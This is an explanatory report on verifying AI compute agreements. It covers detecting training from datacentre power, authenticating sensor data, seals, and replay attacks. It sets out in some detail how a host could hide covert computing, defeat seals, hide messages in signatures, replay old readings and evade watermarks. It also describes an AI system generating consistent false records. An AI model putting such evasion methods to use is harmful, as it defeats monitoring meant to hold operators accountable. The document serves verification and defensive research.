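Operators can smooth power swings in several ways. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that fills the dips by running pointless calculations on the chips. An engineer can switch it on with a single setting. *EasyRider* proposes rack equipment that spreads millisecond swings over thirty seconds or more. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes starting jobs a few seconds apart so their swings partly cancel out. Software is too slow for some grid disturbances, and *From Grid to Chip* (2026)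 presents it as a supplement to other measures.

Smoothing could remove the pattern a verifier would look for. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a detector for the rhythm of training, which repeats about once a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needed at least two meter readings a second.

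The researchers then simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work between pauses defeated the detector, hiding the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small training experiments, this variation also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%.

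These results are encouraging for verification, but they depend on some of the rhythm reaching the meter. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate energy storage large enough to flatten the load completely, which they acknowledge would erase the signal. Equipment that smooths swings over thirty seconds would probably remove most of a one-second rhythm. The verifier could avoid this by placing its meters between the storage and the chips.

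Moving the meter would not help with filler calculations, because the chips draw the extra power. A host could also replace some of the filler with secret work, and the power record might look much the same. An agreement could require operators to use batteries instead of filler, or to submit their filler software for inspection.

Measurements taken close to the chip contain more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) recorded 930 five-second samples of one H200 chip's power draw, at ten million readings a second, and found that training was particularly easy to recognise. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a classifier trained on such recordings distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for unfamiliar families of models. Kimpson and colleagues note that the method withstood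 many, but not all, attempts at disguise. They also doubt that an agreement would give a verifier such close access to the chips.

### Imitating an approved job

Compute accounting by pattern matching relies on each declared job's *signature*, its characteristic record of power use or data traffic. It would fail if a host could complete a job with less computing without changing its signature. Suppose an approved job normally takes 100 chip-hours, and the host finishes it in 60. If the host could make the other 40 look like part of the same job, it could use them for secret work, and the verifier would count all 100 as explained. Baker and colleagues want researchers to test whether this is possible and, if it is, suggest looking for extra measurements or restrictions to prevent it.

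Experimental evidence is still limited. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests signature checks on a single H200 chip and reports finding no earlier experiment that used signals measured outside the chip. The check also depends on reliable reference recordings. If an operator secretly trained a model while the verifier was recording approved jobs, the verifier might learn to accept the signature of training as that of an approved job.

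*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines the related question of how much secret computing a host could hide behind a genuine record of its total energy use. Its measure, β (beta), is the largest amount of hidden work consistent with that record, as a share of what the machine could do in the same period using the declared number format.

The number format matters because chips can calculate faster and with less energy when they use shorter, less precise numbers. On Nvidia A100 chips, one operation in a common 16-bit format took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending largely on the numbers involved. Hidden work in an 8-bit format could take as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation and run twice as fast. Two limits follow, where h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses:

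energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

time limit = (1 − h) × 2

The first limit exists because the verifier must allow for declared work that uses 2.19 picojoules per operation. If the work really uses 1.10, the host can use the difference for secret operations. The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The second limit is the machine time left over, doubled because the hidden work runs twice as fast.

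The smaller of the two limits applies, and the host can hide the most when they are equal. At h = 0.42, both are about 1.16. In theory, a machine that declared work for 42% of its capacity could therefore hide more operations than it could perform in the whole period at the declared format.

This is a worst case, and a real host might not be able to combine all the favourable conditions. The researchers constructed a schedule to match the expected energy use, and its hidden share was at least 0.41. With the strictest additional checks, such as rerunning the declared work under known operating conditions, the theoretical limit fell to 0.059. At a site with 50,000 chips, that would still equal the capacity of about 3,000.

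Kimpson and colleagues assumed a perfect, trusted meter and considered only total energy. A host would find it harder to match a detailed signature as well as total energy, but their results don't show how much harder, so the RAND question about condensed jobs remains open.

### Suppliers and staff

A host could calculate a perfect set of false readings and still fail to get everyone involved to support them. In the earlier example of a site hiding 30 MW, the host had to change nine kinds of record, from electricity bills to repair logs. Other organisations keep their own versions of some of these records. If a foreign chip maker's sales records show 71,000 chips and the host declares 50,000, the host must explain what happened to the other 21,000. The host cannot rewrite those sales records, so they work like a trusted meter.

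Domestic suppliers offer much less protection. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that in the worst case a government conspires with all the companies in its country. Electricity, water and construction companies could then all support the same false account. But Cankaya also notes that a host trying to cheat in secret fails if the verifier catches it even once. The host can improve its chances of avoiding detection by practising on a copy of the monitoring equipment.

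Each part of the deception also involves people. Baker and colleagues estimate that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees. For secret work in a declared data centre, they list the researchers who do it, officials who order it, specialists who defeat the monitoring equipment and staff who manage the computers. A secret data centre would add builders, maintenance workers, suppliers, and finance and legal staff.

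A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose each person who knows about the violation has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.995^(number of people × number of years)

If each person who knows about the false records has an independent 0.5% chance of informing each year, the chance that at least one of 300 people informs in the first year is about 78%. With 30 people, it is 14% in the first year and 53% over five years. The 0.5% is invented, and the real figure could be far lower in a country that punishes informants severely. The false Soviet whaling figures lasted for decades, although crews, scientists and inspectors had all seen the real catches.

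AI makes consistent false records much easier to produce. A host could keep one detailed description of its fictional site and have an AI system generate matching job logs, repair notes and purchase records from it. If an inspector's question forced the host to change one detail, the system could quickly update every later record that depended on it, but it could not change copies the verifier already held.

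This would also reduce the number of clerks and engineers who needed to know about the deception, and so the number of possible informants. But technicians would still see that a supposedly idle hall was running, and the host would still need someone to install a hidden generator or tamper with a meter. AI could help prepare cover stories for these workers, but the host would still have to rely on the workers to keep the secret.

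## How can an inspector know that a reading is genuine?

Even a meter that the verifier owns sits in the host's building and sends its readings over the host's cables. The verifier therefore needs *authentication*, a way to show that data came unaltered from the expected source. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) also applies the term to equipment, because inspectors need to know that the hardware and software report accurately.

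### Simmons's seismic stations

In the early 1970s, Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, was designing seismic stations for a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. The stations would be placed in the Soviet Union to detect underground explosions. According to Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, the United States feared that Soviet technicians would replace the record of an explosion with a record of quiet ground. Encryption could prevent this, but then the Soviet Union could not have read the messages that American equipment was sending from its territory, and those messages might have contained much more than the treaty allowed.

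The host therefore had to be able to read every message without being able to write one. Simmons called this *authentication without secrecy*.

In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. The station would send its data in readable form, followed by an authenticator. This was a short number calculated from the whole message and encrypted with a secret American key. The United States could repeat the calculation to check that nobody had changed the data. After receiving the message, it would give the key to the Soviet Union, which could confirm that the authenticator contained no extra information.

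Both sides relied on the mathematical difficulty of finding a key. The host could not forge a message without working out the key, and the United States could not hide information in the authenticator without finding a key that turned genuine data into an authenticator of its choosing. But the host had to trust the station until the key arrived. Changing keys often could shorten that wait to about the time a signal took to travel to the United States and back by satellite.

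*Digital signatures* removed the wait. A device creates two linked numbers, a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. It condenses each message into a *hash*, a short number that changes unpredictably if anyone alters the message, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but calculating the private key from the public one should take an impractical amount of computing.

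Simmons proposed putting the private key in the instrument package at the bottom of a borehole, where it would erase itself if anyone tampered with the package. The host could hold each message just long enough to check it before it left the country. Each message would also carry a station number, a date, a time and a message number, which would help inspectors detect old readings that had been sent again.

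The United States still could not prove a violation to others. It knew the private key, so the Soviet Union could dismiss an incriminating record as an American forgery. Simmons's solution was to have the host, the verifier and a neutral arbiter each install their own signing device, and to pass every message through all three. No party could then forge a message alone, and the host could not disown one by publishing its own key. If the other two conspired against the verifier, it would still know which messages were genuine, but it could not prove this to an outsider.

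Simmons later turned this into a general rule, in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, that each participant need trust only the part it contributed. Simmons calls the result a complete technical solution, but assumes that the measuring system already exists and that cheats can only manipulate its data. In practice, a host can also tamper with the instrument or with what it measures.

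### Messages hidden in signatures

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) showed that a device can also use signatures to smuggle information past a host who reads and checks every message. In the simplest version, the device has two private keys whose signatures pass the same public check. Signing with one key sends a hidden 0, and signing with the other sends a hidden 1.

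Some signature schemes can hide much more information. They use a new random number for each signature, and the designer can replace that number with a secret message that only someone with the private key can recover. In the two schemes that Simmons analysed, the hidden message could be as long as the open one.

The host could guard against this by insisting on a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, or both sides could help choose the random number.

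### Who holds the key

A signature is useful only if the verifier knows which public key belongs to which instrument. Coram, Hymel and colleagues, in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, describe how Sandia dealt with this in successive versions of an electronic seal that reports when someone opens a container.

The first version shared a secret key with the inspectorate's computer, and staff loaded the key into both by hand. Anyone who stole a copy could forge messages. However, the calculations used so little power that a battery could last several years, and the electronics were simple enough to inspect for hidden features.

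In the second version, the device generated its own key pair and never released the private key. If it detected an intrusion, it destroyed its keys and went back to a default key, which the inspectorate would recognise as a warning. But it sent its public key to the inspectorate over the facility's own network. An operator could have replaced that key with its own, then altered and re-signed each message without the inspectorate noticing.

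In the third version, the inspectorate sets up the device in a secure place, such as its headquarters, where a machine it controls signs the device's public key. The operator cannot forge that signature, so a substituted key would fail the check.

Public keys also let every member of a large agreement check a reading without gaining the ability to forge one. A 1996 Sandia study, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public keys partly for this reason. It also recommended authentication at all critical stations.

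### One picture from an IAEA camera

The IAEA had more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world in 2016, according to *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016). One of its current models watching a pool of spent reactor fuel would take a picture at fixed intervals, from one second to ten minutes or more. Long intervals can be enough in a storage area because moving the fuel requires a crane and takes time.

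Light from the pool falls on an image sensor inside a protected core that can detect an attempt to break in. The core also holds the secret keys and the most important electronics. The camera signs the picture close to the sensor, so there is no long unprotected cable on which someone could substitute another image. It also encrypts the picture to keep it confidential. A *tamper-indicating enclosure* surrounds the camera and is meant to show if anyone has opened it. Inspectors can also attach seals to such equipment.

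The picture is then sent to the IAEA over a network or stored until an inspector collects it. Between July 2024 and June 2025, the agency approved routine remote transmission from light-water reactors in the United Arab Emirates, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). An inspector can check the signature to confirm that the picture came from that camera and has not changed. Software picks out images that show movement, and the inspector compares them with the operations the facility reported.

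Some cameras cannot sign their own pictures. High radiation can rule out digital electronics, so the IAEA sometimes uses analogue cameras connected to equipment elsewhere. *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data* (Simlinger, Rocchi and Hadfi, 2014) describes tests of two substitutes for signing. One uses a chip to monitor the cable for electrical changes, and the other identifies a camera by its sensor's unique noise pattern. Early results were promising, but neither method offers the mathematical protection of a signature.

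The encryption departs from Simmons's rule that the host should be able to read everything. Coram and colleagues likewise assume that the operator does not receive the data. States may accept this from an international agency whose equipment they know, but two rivals installing instruments in each other's territory would probably insist on Simmons's rule.

### What a seal shows

A seal is supposed to show the next inspector that something has been opened, not to keep anyone out. *Passive* seals have no power supply and record an opening as physical damage or a changed pattern. *Active* seals use electronics to monitor themselves continuously. Fournier describes four methods that the IAEA used in 2016.

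| Method | How inspectors check it | What the check can show |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap seal (passive) | They replace it and take it to headquarters, where staff compare markings inside it with earlier records | Whether it is the original and shows signs of opening, but not when an opening took place |
| COBRA fibre-optic seal (passive) | They shine light through the cable on site and compare the pattern with a photograph from installation | The same, but without the journey to headquarters |
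| Electronic optical seal (active) | They read its encrypted log, if necessary from a distance | The date, time and length of each recorded opening |
| Laser map of a weld (passive) | They scan the weld again and compare the two maps | Whether someone has cut and remade the weld |

An electronic seal also lets the operator open a container for ordinary work when no inspector is present. The inspector later compares the seal's log with the declared operations. But the seal depends on a battery, software and secret keys, and an attacker might target any of these.

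The IAEA issues and checks about 16,000 metal cap seals a year. It often pairs them with COBRA seals, so someone who has learned to defeat one kind must also defeat the other.

### The failure record of seals

*Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* (Johnston, Timmons and Warner, 2007) describes the work of a team, formerly at Los Alamos National Laboratory, that studied hundreds of seal designs over 15 years. The team found a way to defeat each one, including passive and electronic seals used in nuclear safeguards. To defeat a seal meant to remove it and then restore or replace it without detection. The attacks were quick and needed only cheap, widely available tools.

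Although the team defeated every seal design, a host might not always succeed in a real facility. The team were specialists who could practise, whereas one visible mistake would expose a host. But a state could also hire specialists and rehearse on copies of the seal for months.

Johnston and colleagues found practical countermeasures for most of the attacks. Staff would have to install and inspect seals differently and get hands-on training in each design's weaknesses. The researchers say this takes more time and money than most security programmes are willing to spend, including those for nuclear safeguards.

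Johnston and colleagues also propose an "anti-evidence" seal, which stores a secret number when an inspector installs it and erases the number as soon as it detects tampering. The inspector later checks that the number is still there. An ordinary seal instead records that tampering has occurred, so an intruder can erase the record or fit a counterfeit. With an anti-evidence seal, a counterfeiter who has to guess a two-byte secret number has one chance in 65,536 of being right. But the seal has to detect the intrusion first, and Johnston and colleagues do not claim that it always would.

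A stolen key could also let an intruder rewrite months of stored readings. To prevent this, the researchers suggest that the device encode each digit with a new random table and then destroy the table. An intruder would know the true digit and its code, but not the code that any other digit would have had. With ordinary decimal digits, the chance of guessing correctly is one in nine for each digit changed, so the chance of changing six is:

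(1/9)^6 = 1 in 531,441

This protects readings made before the break-in. Later readings are less secure, because the intruder may find the unused tables and would then lack only the secret order in which the device was going to use them.

### Two rivals and one instrument

An instrument that satisfies the verifier may alarm the host, which must allow a foreign device into a sensitive building. Developing the instrument jointly is one way to reassure both sides. The IAEA, other inspectorates, member states and commercial suppliers spent more than five years developing the current camera, and the IAEA used independent assessors in its procurement, according to *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014). Rivals could similarly agree on the drawings, the software and the simplest hardware that would work.

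Each side would then want to know that the delivered units matched the design. A manufacturer could supply a batch of identical units, and each side could pick some at random to take apart. Because the sides would choose after delivery, a dishonest manufacturer could not prepare clean units for inspection and altered ones for use. The dismantled units could never go into service, because whoever opened them might have altered them.

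MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the chance of finding at least one altered unit:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share altered)^(number examined)

If someone has altered 10% of a large batch, examining 29 units gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered unit. If only 1% are altered, the same chance requires examining 299. These figures assume that examiners never miss an alteration in a unit they open. If they miss half, the number needed in the 10% case rises from 29 to 59.

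Inspectors can also examine equipment after installation. MIRI describes several levels of effort, from looking at the outside and measuring emissions to opening the case, taking X-rays and destroying a unit in a laboratory. Superficial checks could cover most of a data centre, but dismantling a server interrupts its work.

Chips are the hardest part to check. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the distribution of impurities in the silicon. They added no components and left the layout unchanged, so the sabotage was almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Random dismantling offers limited protection against alterations that examiners would not recognise.

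### Meters, cameras and network taps at AI sites

A power meter would be the easiest instrument to adapt for an AI agreement. Its readings are plain numbers that the host could inspect as they left the site. The host and the verifier could each put a meter on the same cable and compare the results, so neither would have to trust the other's electronics. At research reactors, the IAEA already uses a related instrument that calculates the reactor's power from the temperature and flow of its cooling water.

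The verifier would have to check more than the signature. Baldwin (2014), in *Spent Fuel NDA Project*, writes that before an inspectorate can trust a radiation measurement of spent fuel, it must know, among other things, which item was measured, where it was, how the instrument was set up and whether anything nearby added to the signal or blocked it. For a power meter, the verifier would need to know which cable it was on, whether its scale was right and whether another cable bypassed it.

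A host that has seen the verifier's readings can write a declaration to match, as UNSCOM suspected Iraq of doing. Baldwin expects a nuclear inspectorate to insist on receiving the declaration before it shares its measurements. An AI agreement could likewise require the host to file its account of the month's computing before seeing the verifier's data.

Cameras would raise more objections, since a picture of a computer hall might reveal commercial secrets. The host could check each signed picture before release, as Simmons proposed for seismic data. It could withhold a picture but could not alter one without invalidating the signature, and because the pictures are numbered, it would have to explain any that were missing.

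Network taps are the most difficult case because the traffic is confidential. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that would process all traffic between an AI data centre and the outside world but send the verifier only hashes of it. The host would keep the original data. The verifier could later pick some hashes and require the host to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where computers would check it without revealing it to the verifier. If the host had changed the data, it would no longer match the hash.

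The host would need to be sure that the verifier's device was sending only hashes. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, would give the host an exact copy of the outgoing signal. The host could calculate the same hashes from its own data and compare them with the copy. Both sides could inspect the splitter under a microscope, because it contains no chip.

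A dishonest device might still hide information in the timing or colour of its light pulses. In Cankaya's design, the host's equipment therefore receives the hashes and resends them as new pulses with different timing. A second splitter returns a copy of these pulses to the verifier's device, which confirms that the host has not changed the hashes. Each side relies on its own electronics to check the other's, much as in Simmons's chain of signing devices.

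Ordinary network traffic contains many random numbers, and a host could hide the results of secret work in them. The gateway would also replace these numbers with ones that both sides had generated together. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can control the result.

This gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration model in a few months. They assume that guards and inspections keep traffic from bypassing it. Their aim is to stop the host from getting the results of secret work out of the data centre, not to stop the work itself. Their wider design also uses seals, but never as the only defence against tampering.

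### Cryptography that has to last for decades

Monitoring equipment often stays in use after its designers' assumptions have become outdated. According to *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System* (Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi, 2016), the IAEA's current cameras use technology from about 2007. The agency first installed them in 2010, expected to need replacements from 2025 and wanted each new camera to last at least ten years. A signature scheme chosen when a camera is designed might therefore have to withstand attack for two decades.

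Some schemes fail much sooner. Another mathematician broke one of the two schemes in Simmons's paper on hidden messages in the week after Simmons presented the paper.

The security of RSA, a widely used signature and encryption scheme, depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit number of the kind used in RSA keys. The US standards agency, NIST, had already stopped allowing 1,024-bit RSA keys for new signatures in government systems after 2013.

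Key length matters especially for an AI agreement, because the host would own a great deal of computing power that it could use to try to break a sensor's key. A 1,024-bit RSA key would be a poor choice for a sensor in a large AI data centre. The longer RSA keys in common use are much harder to break.

Large quantum computers could break longer RSA keys too, so governments have been moving to new schemes. Several rely on hard problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. In August 2024, after a public selection process that began in 2016, NIST published two lattice standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Their security depends on nobody finding a much faster way to solve the lattice problems, and no proof rules that out.

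The long public review is a good reason to use ML-DSA in new sensors now, but the scheme may no longer be safe in 2045. A cautious design would sign each reading with two unrelated schemes, so that a forger would have to break both. It would also let engineers replace the schemes later. Because a false update could corrupt the sensor, the device should accept only software that both sides have signed.

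If the signature scheme were broken, the host still could not alter readings that the verifier already held. But those readings would become weaker evidence for anyone else, because the verifier could have forged them after the break. The verifier could prevent this by giving a neutral body a hash of each day's readings when they arrive.

Switching signature schemes can also make Simmons's hidden messages possible again. Some forms of RSA allow only one valid signature for each message, but ML-DSA allows many, and a dishonest device could choose among them to send information. A host that accepted the new scheme would need another safeguard against hidden messages.

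### The air in Xi'an

A valid signature shows which device produced a reading, but not whether the device was measuring what it should. In *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues point out that a camera will correctly sign a picture of a photograph placed in front of its lens. They suggest placing cameras so that each can see another, or projecting an unpredictable pattern of small light spots onto the scene and checking that it appears in the picture. These measures make a false scene harder to stage, but cannot show what is happening outside the camera's view.

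In 2016, environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an exploited this limit to get lower air pollution readings. A monitoring station in the city's Chang'an district sent its readings automatically to the national authorities. The officials entered the station and obstructed its air intake with cotton. The instrument then measured the air that came through the cotton, and if it had signed its readings, the signatures would still have been valid.

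The national monitoring centre noticed during a routine review that the station's readings were clearly too low, and inspectors found the obstruction. The officials had also arranged for surveillance footage from the station to be deleted. A court in Xi'an convicted them in 2017 of damaging a computer information system, although the charge was based on what they had done to the air intake. China's Supreme People's Court later published the case as guidance for other courts. An AI agreement could likewise define tampering to include any interference with what a sensor measures, even if nobody touches the sensor's electronics.

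## Can old normal readings be passed off as new ones?

The officials in Xi'an changed what a working instrument measured. A host could instead leave the instrument alone and send the verifier old readings in place of new ones, which security engineers call *replay*. The host would record a period of ordinary operation in a data centre, then send that recording to the verifier while secret work ran there.

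Replayed readings have the irregularities of real equipment, which invented readings often lack. The meters fluctuate together, the last digits look random, and temperature follows power after the right delay, because the readings were originally genuine. If the originals passed a statistical test, the copies will pass it too, since only the date is wrong. To catch a replay, the verifier needs evidence of *freshness*, meaning that the instrument took the reading at the time claimed.

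### The displays at Natanz

The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Langner (2013) analysed its code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* and found two separate attacks. The code shows what the attackers intended, but it is unclear how many of the plant's controllers they infected.

The older attack recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then played them in a continuous loop to the plant's control program and control-room screens while it raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Operators and automatic alarms would have received normal values.

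The newer attack, which changed the speed of the centrifuges' rotors, suspended the normal control program, so the speeds stored in the controller's memory stopped updating. Rotors normally spin at a constant speed, so any display of these frozen values would have looked right, even while the rotors slowed from 63,000 revolutions a minute almost to a standstill. Staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection. Many accounts say that this attack replayed readings too, which Langner calls the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

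In both attacks, the readings were already wrong when they left the controller, so a device further along the line could have signed them without detecting the error.

The 21-second loop would have repeated about 171 times an hour, so a simple search for exact repeats could have found it within minutes. A host with years of genuine records could avoid exact repeats by using each stretch only once, and could choose one from a day with similar weather and declared workload.

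### Why the usual alarm stays silent

Many plants compare each reading with a prediction from a model. A common detector then calculates a normalised squared error:

score = (reading − prediction)² / normal variance

The normal variance is the average squared difference in honest operation, so the score averages 1 when nothing is wrong. An alarm sounds if the score rises too far.

The engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli studied how replay affects this detector. They assume an attacker who does not understand how the plant works but knows that it should be in a *steady state*, with readings that fluctuate around a stable pattern. CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, an abstract of the work, compares this attacker to an intruder who plays back old security video.

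For a large class of systems, the score soon averages 1 under replay as well. The old readings have the same statistics as live ones, and the model corrects its predictions with each reading it receives, so it starts to follow the recording. Liu, Yan and colleagues, in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, describe the two signals as indistinguishable after a short transition. A detector that gives false alarms on 1% of honest readings will then give alarms on about 1% of replayed ones, so its alarms don't help the verifier distinguish the two. In the remaining systems, the gap between prediction and recording grows, and the detector catches the replay.

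### A secret disturbance

*Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2015) describes a remedy called *physical watermarking*. The defender makes small, secret, random changes to the plant's controls and checks that their effects appear in the readings, since an old recording cannot contain those effects.

Suppose the verifier controls a bank of electric heaters in a data centre and varies their power at random. Let W be the normal variance of the prediction error at the site meter, and U the variance that the heaters add to the readings. In the simplest case, where the predictions do not depend on earlier readings, the average scores are:

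honest readings: W / W = 1

replayed readings: (W + U + U) / W = 1 + 2U/W

The prediction includes only today's heater changes and the recording includes only the old ones, so each set of changes contributes one U.

If predictions are typically wrong by 0.3 MW, W is 0.09. Heaters that typically vary the load by 0.3 MW would raise the average score under replay from 1 to 3, while variations of 0.1 MW would raise it only to 1.22. The verifier could not detect such a small increase from one score, because individual scores vary widely by chance. But the average of a thousand independent honest scores would usually lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so the verifier could detect the increase by waiting for that many scores.

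A larger watermark is easier to detect but disturbs the plant more, so Liu, Yan and colleagues limit the loss of performance and calculate the watermark that gives the best detection within that limit. Their method learns how the plant responds while it runs, and assumes that nobody attacks the plant during that time. A treaty verifier could not safely assume that a host would refrain from tampering while the method was learning.

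### Stolen water

*A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS* (Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra, 2022) tests watermarking on a scaled-down city water network with six consumer tanks. In its scenario, a thief diverts water and replays normal readings to hide the loss. When the thief replayed every sensor and valve reading that an ordinary cumulative detector used, the detector missed the theft.

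The researchers then varied the opening of each tank's inlet valve at random between 25% and 45%, a range that still met demand on average. They used a statistical test to check whether the prediction errors in each batch of readings had the spread that a watermark should produce. Larger batches made the test more reliable but delayed the result.

| Readings in each batch | Replays detected, tanks 1–5 | Replays detected, tank 6 |
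|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67–88% | 53% |
| 60 | 72–91% | 57% |
| 120 | 89–100% | 60% |
| 250 | 100% | 71% |
| 500 | 100% | 81% |

Ahmed and colleagues chose 250 readings as the best compromise and say that false alarms were lowest at that size. But their results table lists only detected and missed attacks, not the false-alarm rate. A detector can catch every replay by raising alarms too readily, so the 100% figures are hard to judge.

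The experiment also showed practical limits. Small valve movements had no visible effect on the flow, and opening the valve beyond 45% made little further difference. Frequent movements use energy and wear out equipment, and the method does not suit equipment that can only be on or off.

The thief in this experiment never replayed a recording that already contained a watermark. Such a recording might have passed, because the test looked for the general spread of watermarked readings. The verifier can catch such a recording by checking for the exact sequence of random changes, as in the heater example.

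*On the use of watermark-based schemes to detect cyber-physical attacks* (Rubio-Hernan, De Cicco and Garcia-Alfaro, 2017) showed that attackers who learn how a plant responds can often evade a watermark whose statistical pattern stays the same. Switching between several watermarks caught some of these attackers, but worked less well against those who fitted a mathematical model of the plant. A host would probably already have such a model. If it could also see the heaters' changes as they happened, it could calculate their effects and add them to old readings.

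### Sensors that only listen

Most sensors proposed for treaties, such as cameras, power meters and network taps, record but do not control anything, so the verifier needs another way to make each reading depend on when it was taken.

| Method | What a fresh reading must contain | Who holds the secret | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter or trusted clock | The next number in the series, or the correct time, with a valid signature | The instrument, which stores the signing key | A stolen key, a reset clock, or an old signal fed into the instrument |
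| Unpredictable request | The requested action, before a deadline | The inspector, until the request | A live imitation or a physical replica |
| Random light or test source | The correct pattern at the correct moment | The verifier's equipment | A device that detects the pattern and adds it to a false scene |
| Computing task at a secret time | The right answer, and matching changes in power and heat | The verifier, until the task begins | Other chips that do the task, or its calculated effect added to old readings |
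| Grid frequency | The same small variations as a log kept elsewhere on the grid | Nobody | The current variations copied into an old recording |

The cheapest protection is to number each message with a counter, as Simmons proposed for his seismic stations. But the number only shows when the instrument signed the reading. If someone feeds an old electrical signal into the instrument, it will give that signal a new number.

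A clock can even help a host cheat. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) considers a host that knows when inspectors will measure a nuclear warhead. Malicious code in the radiation detector could inflate the count during that period, so that a warhead with 10% of its nuclear material missing would appear complete. The code would do nothing during tests at other times.

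Vavrek and colleagues propose challenging the whole instrument. Before handing it over, the inspector measures a known radioactive source with a secret series of random settings for voltage, signal strength and measuring time. After getting it back, the inspector repeats the series. At each energy level, the two counts give a score:

score = (first count − second count)² / (first count + second count)

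The scores should average about 1, because radioactive decay is random. A much higher average suggests tampering, and a much lower one is also suspicious, because two genuine measurements should not agree so closely. An instrument that replayed the first series would score 0. The method detected both kinds of tampering that the researchers tried on a laboratory detector. The inspector must repeat the test before the host can undo its changes.

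### Requests that nobody can predict

An inspector watching a live video can ask staff to hold up a new code or open a particular server. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend such unscripted requests because an old recording cannot show the response. They also warn that AI can now generate false video in real time, so a cheat could fake the response live. They suggest adding cameras that film each other and laser scanners that detect movement, so that a cheat would have to defeat several systems at once.

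It is harder to fake a response to a physical request. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that an inspector could choose a chip by serial number and require the owner to deliver it to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The deadline would leave little time to bring the chip back from another country. Staff would still have to check that the chip was not a replica with the right label.

Some chips can also reply to a server's message themselves, using a secret key, while the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply over fibre within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip at most 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can delay a reply to hide a chip's location, or use unusually fast connections to make the chip seem closer than it is. The verifier should therefore base the distance limit on the speed of light, not on typical internet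 delays. A valid reply shows that something with the chip's key answered just now, but not what the chip has been computing.

### Lights, mirrors and computing tasks

The random spots of light that Baldwin and colleagues propose for cameras are a form of watermark. Their laboratory model used lights of four colours, packaged so that nobody would have to install anything in the monitored room. The spots can be too faint for people to notice, as long as software can find them by comparing successive pictures. A clock on the wall would be much less useful, because the host could set it to any time. The published test showed that the optical system worked, but did not measure how often it would catch an attack.

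Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, used radio waves to monitor a sealed storage container. The container held steel drums, two antennas and 20 small motorized mirrors. Each combination of mirror angles makes the waves bounce around the container differently, which changes the signal at the receiving antenna.

During one visit, the inspector chooses many random combinations, records the response to each and keeps the list secret. Later, the inspector sends a combination from a distance, and the host must return the response within a short agreed time. The next combination follows perhaps a minute later, so the host has little time to tamper in between. The inspector uses each listed combination only once and mixes in unlisted ones, which the host cannot tell from the listed ones. In the experiment, moving a drum by about one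 millimetre noticeably changed the response.

There are too many possible responses for the host to record them all. Each mirror has at least eight positions that produce distinguishable signals, so 20 mirrors give 8^20, or about 10^18, combinations. But a host could train an AI model to predict the responses. The researchers' model failed after training on about a million examples. They estimate that it would succeed with about 11 million, which would take around eight weeks to collect. Monitoring for several years would therefore need more mirrors or some other way to make the responses harder to predict.

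Tobisch and colleagues list data centres among the method's possible uses. It would probably suit a sealed store of spare chips better than a working computer hall, where every repair would change the signal.

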